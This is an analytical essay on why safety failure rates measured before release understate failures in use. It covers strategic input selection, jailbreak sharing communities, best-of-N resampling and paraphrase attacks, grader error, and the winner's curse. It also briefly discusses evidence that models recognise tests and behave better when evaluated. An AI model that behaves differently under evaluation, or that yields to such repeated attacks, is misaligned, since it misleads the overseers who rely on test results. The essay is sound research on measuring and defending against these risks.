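# Adverse selection in AI safety evaluation: failure rates when users choose the inputs

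## What a safety rate measures, and what changes when users choose the inputs

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something its developer has ruled out, such as explaining how to make a weapon or spending a user's money without asking. Developers run most of these tests before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Readers usually take away a failure rate, which is the share of inputs from a stated distribution that lead to a harmful or disallowed result. The distribution describes which inputs turn up and how often. After release, users choose the inputs instead of the developer, and some users learn where the model fails and send more of their requests there. Choosing inputs with that knowledge is called strategic selection, and it can push the failure rate in use well above the rate in the test. Economists call the general problem adverse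 selection, in which the better-informed side of a market brings mainly the deals that are bad for the other side.

### How evaluators arrive at the number

A tester collects inputs, the model answers them, a grader marks each answer as a failure or not, and the tester averages the marks to get a failure rate. The grader may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, denies that a harm rate is a property of the model. The rate depends jointly on the model, how testers elicit answers, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means) and the sampling, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

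For strategic selection, the choice of inputs matters most. The main safety benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The model would have a different, presumably much lower, failure rate on a random sample of ChatGPT prompts. Neither figure is the model's "true" rate, and a claim that a model fails 2% of the time is incomplete without a description of the inputs.

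An average failure rate can also hide a small set of inputs on which failure is common. OpenAI tested models in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, produced unintended outcomes at an overall rate of 18.8% when it ran without its usual policy on asking for confirmation. The rate was 38.0% for unauthorized transactions and 0.8% for service disruption, so a user hoping to profit from the model's mistakes would give it tasks that involve purchases.

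Suppose a model fails on nine in ten requests of one rare type, which makes up a thousandth of all requests, and never fails on anything else. A tester with a representative test set, whose inputs match the expected mix of ordinary use, would measure a failure rate of 0.09%. If users learn about these failures and the rare type grows to a tenth of all requests, the failure rate in use rises to 9%, a hundred times higher, even though the model hasn't changed.

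### Who does the selecting, and what they know

Ordinary users know the least, because they see only what they asked for and whether they got it. Most have no interest in the model's defences. They want a story finished, and they try again when the model refuses. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied story requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those sent after a refusal were resends, compared with 8% of those sent after any other reply. About 36% of the resends were not refused. Of the prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues could trace to an earlier version, 94% had that version in a different conversation, so a developer who examined conversations one at a time would miss most of this trial and error.

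Asking again works because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that with *p* at 1%, ninety attempts give a chance of about 60%. They also sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, 100 times each to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model. An automated grader that checked for specific and convincing answers counted half the requests as successes.

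A model can become more vulnerable to repeated attempts even when the average success rate of a single attempt barely changes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, on two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

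Members of a community can skip the trial and error by using what has worked for other people, without knowing anything about the model. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, read Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and found users asking for tested ways around the content filters and passing them on. Many of the methods shared this way are jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is worth sharing because it works across a wide range of harmful requests, so the next user only has to paste in their own.

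*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people shared universal jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024. Logged-in users voted jailbreaks up if they worked and down if they did not, and the site ranked them by net votes, so a visitor with no skill could start from the top. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of jailbreaks from online communities, found that 42.9% of them first appeared on the chat platform Discord. The average success rate was 2.8% for attacks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. These averages understate the risk from later users, because they include all the attacks that people try once and drop, while later users can pick the ones that worked from a ranking.

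Deliberate attackers may know a good deal about a defence, and they adapt by changing their attacks according to how it responds. Testers often use an easier substitute, a static attack set, which is a fixed list of known attacks that they reuse on each new model or defence. OpenAI tested Astra both ways. For the static set, attacker models wrote prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse on it. Because this set selects for the earlier models' weak spots, a new model's good score shows that those weak spots have closed, but it doesn't show what a search aimed at the new model would find. In the adaptive test, the attackers probed the model over several turns and adjusted to its answers. When they had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all *n*.

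The results of such tests are usually given as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of either attempts or target tasks. The two denominators can give very different rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides by the number of responses evaluated. It also gives the rate of unsafe responses to the same requests before any attack, since a model may respond unsafely to some of them anyway. In much of the research literature, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, the denominator is the number of harmful goals, and a goal counts as met if one of many tries succeeds. They re-examined a published comparison in which an attack with 392 responses per request to choose from scored 89%, and an attack with only one response per request scored 31%.

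### Drift, overfitting, grader error and test recognition

Several other things can make a measured rate differ from the rate in use, and they call for different remedies.

The mix of requests changes for reasons unrelated to a model's mistakes. Students send more essay questions at exam time, and a new feature attracts new customers. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the system's behaviour on each input stays the same. Ordinary drift of this kind may raise or lower the failure rate. Strategic selection is also a covariate shift, but it raises the failure rate because it moves the mix towards inputs that the model gets wrong.

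Drift and adverse selection can be hard to tell apart in practice. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. However, they assumed that the people writing the jailbreaks did not know about the detector. Those people were choosing prompts to get past the chatbots, so for the detector the change was drift. We can therefore infer little from the 5.5% about how the detector would perform against someone trying to evade it.

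Overfitting to a public benchmark happens when the developer adapts to the test. Training on the test prompts, or on very similar ones, raises the score without making the model safer in general. Kaur lists, among the conditions for any inference from test to deployment, that a pass must be evidence of a real safety property rather than of having learned to pass. Fresh, private test prompts would largely prevent overfitting, but they don't address strategic selection by users, because a fresh sample of ordinary traffic still gives the failure rate for ordinary traffic.

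Grader error can swamp everything else. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time if every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time under the grader that looked for specific and convincing answers. Part of the explanation turned up when they read the answers from one of the models: 31 of the 50 had merely translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues write the general relation as

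measured rate = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *FPR* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46% because the grader makes different mistakes on the two. Selection can make this worse. Someone who searches many answers for one the grader will accept is also searching for the grader's false positives.

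The last confusion is between strategic selection and a model recognising that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models do recognise tests, including an analysis by Anthropic of its models' internal representations. That analysis found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, against under 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is too low even when the test contains exactly the requests that users will send. The paper distinguishes this from distribution shift because the task stays the same while the model's response changes. Under strategic selection, users change which requests the model receives, and it may respond to each one exactly as it did in the test.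 Both effects can make a model look safer than it is at the same time, so a rise in the failure rate after release is not enough to identify which one caused it.

### What a representative rate is good for

A representative rate is still useful, because most people who use a chatbot are not looking for its weak spots. For them, the expected number of incidents is the number of requests times the failure probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation. At ten million requests a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means about a hundred incidents daily. The estimate also depends on what counts as an incident. In that study, one model produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, and whether that is a safety failure depends on the purpose.

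Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, separate two purposes that evaluations tend to mix: stress-testing a model in situations that ordinary traffic almost never contains, and finding out what goes wrong in use and how often. For the second, they sample real conversations uniformly and have the new model write the next reply, which avoids the distortion that comes from picking prompts because they cause trouble. A developer needs this kind of estimate, rather than results from a collection of hard cases, to know how much harm ordinary users will encounter. But the estimate assumes that users will keep sending roughly what they sent before.

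When people who know a system's weak spots choose the inputs, an average failure rate over ordinary traffic does not stay meaningful on its own. The failure rate for the worst identifiable group of inputs might stay meaningful, and so might the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to break through. The evidence includes mathematical results on how far selection can move a failure rate and which guarantees hold when an opponent picks every input. Other evidence comes from businesses that faced the problem earlier, in home buying and payment fraud. The evidence on AI systems themselves comes from experiments with adaptive attackers, observations of traffic after a weakness became known, and forecasts that developers checked after release.

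## How far selection can raise a failure rate

How far strategic selection can raise a failure rate depends on how concentrated the failures are and how much more common the inputs that cause them can become. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of a representative test set. Questions about an obscure file format make up 0.5% of the set, and the model fails on 15% of them. It fails on about one in 4,000 of the other requests. After release, users learn of this weakness, and questions about the format grow from 0.5% to 10% of requests. Failures on these questions now contribute 10% × 15% = 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which rises to about 1.52%, fifteen times the rate in the test.

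### The covariance identity

For each input *x*, let *T*(*x*) be its share of the test distribution, *D*(*x*) its share of requests in deployment, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the model fails on it. The traffic weight *w*(*x*) = *D*(*x*)/*T*(*x*) is how many times as common the input is in deployment as in the test. In the example, the weight is 20 inside the region (10% over 0.5%) and about 0.90 outside it (90% over 99.5%).

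The deployment failure rate is the sum of *D*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over all inputs. Because *D* equals *T* times *w*, that sum is also the average of *w* × *f* over the test distribution. Statisticians use this step to estimate error under a new distribution. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes how weighting each data point by the ratio *w* makes that estimate unbiased. A developer can't do this before release because nobody knows the weights yet.

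The average of *w* over the test distribution is always 1, since the deployment shares add up to 1. Subtracting the test rate therefore gives

deployment rate − test rate = E[*wf*] − E[*w*] × E[*f*] = Cov(*w*, *f*),

where E is an average over the test distribution and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the example it comes to 1.42 percentage points, the difference between 1.52% and 0.1%.

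A large change in traffic does not by itself raise the failure rate. If requests in Portuguese double but the model fails as often in Portuguese as in other languages, the covariance is zero and the failure rate does not change. Strategic selection raises the failure rate because it makes the covariance positive.

Biologists know this relation as the Price equation, in which the covariance between a trait and reproductive success gives the effect of natural selection on the trait's average. Meng (2018) gives a version for surveys in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writing the error of a sample average as the product of three factors, one of which is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the person ends up in the data. Even a tiny correlation can make a large sample much less informative. If New York State tests 10,000 of its 19.4 million people for Covid,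 and infection has a correlation of only 0.005 with getting tested, the results estimate the infection rate about as accurately as 20 random tests would.

### The ceiling, and the worst case below it

If no input is more than *k* times as common in deployment as in the test, every weight *w* is at most *k*. The deployment rate, which is the average of *w* × *f*, is therefore at most *k* times the test rate. In the example, *k* is 20 and the ceiling is 2%. The actual rate is lower because a quarter of the test failures lie outside the region, where inputs are slightly less common in deployment than in the test.

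Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) derive a tighter limit in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They look for the subpopulation with the highest average loss among all those that make up at least a share *α* of the data. A subpopulation with share *α* becomes 1/*α* times as common if it takes over all the traffic, so a limit of *k* on the traffic weight corresponds to *α* = 1/*k*. To find the worst case, an evaluator ranks the inputs by failure probability and averages over the worst share *α*, which in finance is called conditional value-at-risk. With *k* at 20, the worst 5% of inputs consists of the region plus nine times as many ordinary inputs, and the average is again 1.52%. The users in the example have therefore already raised the failure rate as far as this limit allows for people who know only the region.

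Li and colleagues also start from a maximum acceptable loss and calculate the smallest subpopulation that still meets it. For a developer who accepts a failure rate of up to 1%, *α* is about 7.7% here, so the model would stay within that limit as long as no input became more than 13 times as common.

These answers depend on what the people selecting the prompts know. Suppose that 15% of the prompts in the region always cause a failure and the rest never do. Someone who knows only the topic will make the model fail 15% of the time there, while someone with a list of the failing prompts can make it fail every time. A crowd with a list of all failing prompts, including those outside the region, reaches the full 2% ceiling at the same *k*. Li and colleagues account for this through the attributes that define a subpopulation, which an evaluator may choose coarsely or finely. They found that the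 errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied significantly across combinations of age and race, which a breakdown by one attribute at a time would obscure. Multicalibration makes predictions accurate across a large collection of such overlapping groups.

The ceiling's main weakness is that *k* can be very large. If a type of request makes up a millionth of the test set and a tenth of later traffic, *k* is 100,000, and the ceiling exceeds 100% unless the failure rate on the test set is one in 100,000 or lower. A developer needs a reason to believe *k* is smaller, such as a cap on how many requests of one type the service will accept.

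### What a test without failures can prove

The calculations so far assumed known failure probabilities, but a tester has to estimate them from a sample. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random expects five from the bad region. The chance of seeing no failure from that region is (1 − 0.005 × 0.15)^1000, or about 47%, and the chance of seeing no failure of any kind is about 37%. A tester who already suspected the region could try 20 questions there and would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure.

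How much should a clean result change anyone's mind? Kaur answers with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is riskier divided by its probability if the model is safer. With harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the riskier and the safer model, zero failures in *n* independent prompts give

*Λ* = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*.

Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. If none of the answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Someone who started at even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% probability. Exactly one harmful answer would make the ratio 1.54 and the probability 61%.

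Higher harm rates are much easier to tell apart by testing. If the rate could be either 1% or 0.5%, 458 prompts with no harmful response are enough to shift the odds tenfold toward 0.5%. Kaur concludes that dismissing all safety benchmarks goes too far, and I think the arithmetic supports this for common harms.

For rare harms there is a boundary. If a tester can afford at most *N* prompts, wants the odds of the riskier model to fall to a fraction *τ* of what they were, and compares it with a model whose harm rate is *r* times as high, the lowest harm rate for which this is possible is about

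*p*_min = −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

With 100,000 prompts, and both *τ* and *r* at one half, the boundary lies at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one harmful answer in about 72,000. Below that rate, no passive benchmark (a list of prompts fixed in advance) of feasible size can provide even this modest evidence of safety. Stricter standards quickly raise the number of prompts needed. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs 92,097 prompts with no harmful answers at a harm rate of 0.01%.

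Kaur's numbers are for roughly independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 among results from the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Strategic selection adds a problem that testing more prompts cannot solve. A test of 1,000 random inputs with no failures supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.3% on the test distribution. If *k* is at most 20, the deployment rate is then below 6%. Without a limit on *k*, the test result puts no bound on the deployment rate. Kaur shows this with a simple example in which all the harm lies in a region that makes up a negligible share of the test distribution but nearly all of the deployment distribution.

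A better search can provide much more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur describes any testing procedure by two numbers, the chance that it breaks an unsafe model and the chance that it breaks a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single campaign that finds nothing makes the unsafe hypothesis nine times less likely relative to the safe one. A passive benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1% needs about 4,400 prompts to match that. If both chances are 90%, a campaign that finds nothing provides no evidence, even though the procedure breaks unsafe models just as often. These figures are illustrative, and to get real ones a laboratory would have to run the procedure on a model known to have the weakness and estimate how often it breaks acceptable models. It would also have to count a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if the expert adapted each prompt to the last answer.

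The running example shows the same thing when the model is compared with a repaired version that fails in the region as rarely as elsewhere. The likelihood ratio of the original model to the repaired one is 0.47 after a clean run of 1,000 random inputs and 0.04 after a clean run of 20 inputs from the region. The 20 targeted inputs give much stronger evidence, though only about this one weakness.

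### Repeated attempts and shared successes

If a model fails on 1% of attempts, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of at least one failure. In the bad region, where the model fails on 15% of attempts, ten attempts give a chance of about 80%.

Attempts may not be independent, because requests differ. Suppose the 1% is an average over a hundred requests, one that always works and 99 that never do. Someone who picks a request at random each time and will accept any harmful answer still has a 63% chance of getting one in 100 attempts. Someone who wants the answer to one particular request and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance.

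Real models fall between these cases. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across prompts approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law, because a few prompts needed very many attempts to succeed. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt broke it within the attempt limit, so there were no such prompts to slow the average.

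In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast success rates over repeated attempts. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success chances of different requests. The share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts then falls roughly as *N*^−*α*, where *α* is a parameter of the curve. In one simulated setting with an average success chance of 9% per attempt, the formula gives a success rate of about 74% after 100 attempts. If every request had the same 9% chance, the rate would be above 99.9%. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They warn that the fitted values may change with the set of requests.

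The effect of selection is large even without a jailbreak. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

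The wording of a request affects the failure rate as much as the user's persistence does. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request and found that a paraphrase could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

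When users share prompts that worked, the effect depends on whether they succeeded because of the model's random choice of words or because of the prompt's wording. Suppose 1,000 people make one attempt each at a 1% chance, which gives ten successes on average. If the model's randomness was responsible, sharing the prompt changes nothing, since it still works 1% of the time for the next person. If the wording was responsible, the group needs about 100 attempts to find a good one, and the remaining 900 people can copy it. If the copied prompt works half the time, the total is about 450 successes instead of ten. Attempts are no longer independent after the first success, and one formerly rare input makes up a much larger share of the traffic.

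### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Since many requests have a small chance of failure rather than none, a developer can learn something from tests in which nothing went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those small chances to predict how bad the worst request will be in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample a few hundred or a thousand queries from the distribution of interest.
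2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
5. For a deployment of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

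The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws approaches one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of *S* is nearly linear far out in the tail, so −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the worst in a thousand has one in 1,000, extending the line gives about 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

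Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some missed by much more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

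They also use the same fitted tail to calculate the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

All this assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. In the covariance identity, every traffic weight is then 1 and only the volume grows. In the running example, a developer could use such a forecast to estimate that about 1,000 requests in a million would fail, and perhaps how bad the worst failure would be. The forecast could not predict the 15,200 failures that follow when a tenth of the traffic moves to the bad region. Jones and colleagues say that they study attackers who do not adapt, and that real ones may.

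Later methods measure rare failures better, but they keep this assumption. Angell and colleagues have a grader judge whole answers rather than relying on a specific harmful sentence. They sample from a version of the model steered towards harm, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrased requests predicted the worst case in the other 70% well, but the split was random, so both parts had the same distribution.

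*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare model behaviour without access to the model's internals. The method keeps the worst-scoring prompts from a random sample, generates variations that score at least as badly, and repeats. Multiplying together the shares kept in each round gives the overall probability. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to runaway and repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The results differed substantially between prompt distributions, and they caution against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

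### One attacker against a large testing team

If the distribution may change, a developer could try to find and repair every weak spot before anyone exploits it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson gives a reason to doubt that effort alone is enough. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who defends it, has 10 million hours. Anderson writes that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian 100,000, but that there is only a 10% chance Brian has found Paddy's bug.

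Anderson's printed results do not follow from his inputs. With a million bugs, a tester finds one per 1,000 hours, so Paddy does find one a year. Brian finds about 10,000, and the chance that he has found Paddy's is 1 − e^(−0.01), or 1%. Brian would need 100,000,000 hours of testing a year to reach Anderson's figures. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because at the stated effort Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance of having found any particular bug.

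The same thing can happen with a model. If the bad region of the example is split into 5,000 unrelated weak spots, each a millionth of the test distribution, the measured failure rate is still 0.1%. A tester who runs a million random inputs has only a 14% chance of seeing a particular weak spot fail, but an attacker who tries inputs at random will see one of the 5,000 fail after about 1,300 attempts. If a tenth of all traffic then moves to that weak spot, the failure rate rises to 1.5%, as before.

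Real weaknesses vary in size, and testers and attackers both tend to find the large ones first, so their discoveries will overlap more than in Anderson's model, where all bugs are equally hard to find. Anderson also mentions ways to overcome the defender's disadvantage. One is to make the critical part of a system small enough to search completely. Another is to remove many bugs with a single fix. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them all without anyone having to find each one.

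## The winner's curse in theory and in algorithmic home buying

Anderson's attacker has to search for a weak spot before he can use it. In many markets, the better-informed side already knows where the other side's estimate is wrong and only has to decide whether to deal. Economists have studied such markets since 1970. In these markets, the buyer's loss can be measured in money and compared with the estimate the buyer relied on, a comparison that AI evaluation mostly lacks.

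### Used cars and oil leases

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market for used cars in which each owner knows how good the car is and buyers know only the average. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. The average car is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to a buyer, so buyers might offer 75. Owners who value their cars above 75 then keep them, and the remaining cars are worth only 56.25 to buyers on average. If buyers cut the price to 56.25, more owners withdraw. Each round lowers the price by another quarter until nobody trades, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

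The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions of oil leases, where the curse can arise even if the seller has no private knowledge. In *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), Capen, Clapp and Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why companies earned less than expected on tracts in the Gulf of Mexico. Each company estimates what a tract is worth, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win. Suppose the tract is worth $10 million and each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million. The highest of four independent estimates averages $13.1 million, and the highest of sixteen averages $15.3 million. A company that bids its full estimate will usually overpay when it wins, so it should bid further below its estimate the more rivals it has.

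In both markets, the buyer's estimates are right on average across everything on offer but too high for what the buyer ends up buying. Similarly, a failure rate from a representative test can be right for the inputs the test represents but wrong for the ones users choose.

### Acquiring a company

Samuelson and Bazerman turned Akerlof's example into a bargaining experiment in 1985. A buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for a company. The seller knows the company's value *v*, but the buyer knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company is worth 1.5*v* to the buyer, who must decide how much to bid.

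The seller accepts a bid *b* only if *v* is at most *b*, so the companies the buyer gets are worth *b*/2 to their sellers on average. They are worth 1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b* to the buyer, who therefore loses 25% of the price on average. A bid of 60, for example, succeeds 60% of the time and buys a company worth 45 to the buyer on average, a loss of 15. Since a bid succeeds with probability *b*/100, the expected loss per offer is *b*²/400, and the best bid is zero.

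People bid far more than that. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) describe the mistake as a failure of inference. A "cursed" bidder correctly predicts how often the seller will accept, but ignores what acceptance reveals about the company. This bidder values the company at 75 whether or not the seller accepts, and so expects a profit of (*b*/100) × (75 − *b*), which is highest at a bid of 37.5. That bid actually loses about 3.5 on average.

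Overeagerness could also explain high bids, but Holt and Sherman found in 1994 that changing the range of values could make buyers bid too little. Suppose values run from 50 to 110. The best bid is now 100, because a higher offer attracts better companies as well as more of them. A cursed bidder overlooks the improvement in quality and bids only 85. Cohen and Li show that their theory predicts the direction of the error in both kinds of experiment.

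According to Cohen and Li, the winner's curse in laboratory auctions persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among very experienced bidders. In a 1989 laboratory experiment by Dyer and colleagues, construction managers who bid for contracts in their work did no better than students. Dyer and colleagues expected the curse to be strongest in new markets and in those with a high turnover of participants. A company launching a new kind of AI product is in a similar position to bidders in a new market, because it has had few chances to learn how its customers' choices relate to its own mistakes.

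### Refused borrowers and refused prompts

In lending, the better-informed party is the borrower, who can apply to several banks. Thorsten Broecker's *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (1990) models banks that test applicants independently and cannot see whom other banks have turned down. Suppose 80% of applicants would repay a loan, and each bank's test passes 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. If a bank tests the whole population, 5.3% of the people it accepts will default. A second bank with an equally accurate test might see only the applicants the first bank refused. Two thirds of them would not repay, and 31% of those who pass the second test will default.

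If applicants start at a random bank and keep trying after each refusal, the default rate among accepted applicants is 8.3% with two banks and 18% with ten. The rate with ten banks is close to the 20% that the banks would get by lending to everyone, because a bad risk has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. Each test is as accurate as before, and each bank could confirm this on a random sample of the population.

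Users can treat AI models the same way, trying a prompt on a second model after the first refuses it. A developer that tested its safeguards on ordinary traffic may then receive a stream of requests that other models have already refused. The users in WildChat who sent a prompt again after a refusal were doing this within a single service, where each new attempt gave them another chance to get past the same safeguards.

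The comparison with lending fails in several ways. The errors in Broecker's tests are independent, while models from different companies may refuse the same requests, which makes trying several models less useful. The models may also share weaknesses, so that one jailbreak works on several of them. A borrower's ability to repay stays the same from bank to bank, but a user can rewrite a prompt after every refusal. And although the seller in the company example knows the value exactly, users often don't know which prompt will work until they try some or copy one that worked for someone else.

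Unlike a bank, which eventually learns who defaulted and can charge more for risky loans, an AI developer may never learn that an answer helped someone do harm, and it usually charges that person the same subscription as everybody else. But the market need not unravel as Akerlof's does, because ordinary users still get what they pay for when other people misuse the model. They have a reason to leave only if the developer responds with safeguards so strict that the model refuses harmless requests.

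### Choosing the best score

In the examples from used cars, companies and lending, the other party selects. A developer can make a similar error without users' involvement by testing several models or defences and releasing the one with the best score. Each score may be right on average, but the best one tends to belong to a candidate that was lucky in the test. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

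Suppose a developer tests sixteen defences on 1,000 prompts each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 5%. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the lowest of the sixteen will average about 3.8%. If the developer picks the defence with the lowest rate and reports that rate, it will understate the true failure rate by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

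Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the expected overstatement when a developer compares candidates on a fresh set of test items:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates, and *κ* is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. For sixteen candidates, *κ* is about 1.77. In the example, *h*² is zero because the defences are equally good, so the winner's advantage is entirely luck.

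Hu and Tang studied the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. They measured accuracy on tasks such as question classification and arithmetic rather than safety, but the statistics are the same. When a model reused the same 16 test items to judge every rewrite, its final score exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first made the model worse.

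A developer can correct for the optimizer's curse by testing the chosen defence on prompts that played no part in the choice. The expected result is then 5%, the true rate. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and the last instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A fresh sample corrects the reported rate but doesn't improve the choice. Hu and Tang also tried a rule that picks a candidate on one half of the items and confirms it on the other, but over whole runs it did no better than keeping whatever scored best.

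Fresh samples from the original distribution can't remove the effect of selection by users. The measured failure rate will stay at about 5% however many samples the developer draws, even after users have moved to the requests on which the defence fails. In the covariance identity, these samples improve the estimate of the test rate but don't measure the covariance.

### When predictions replace measurements

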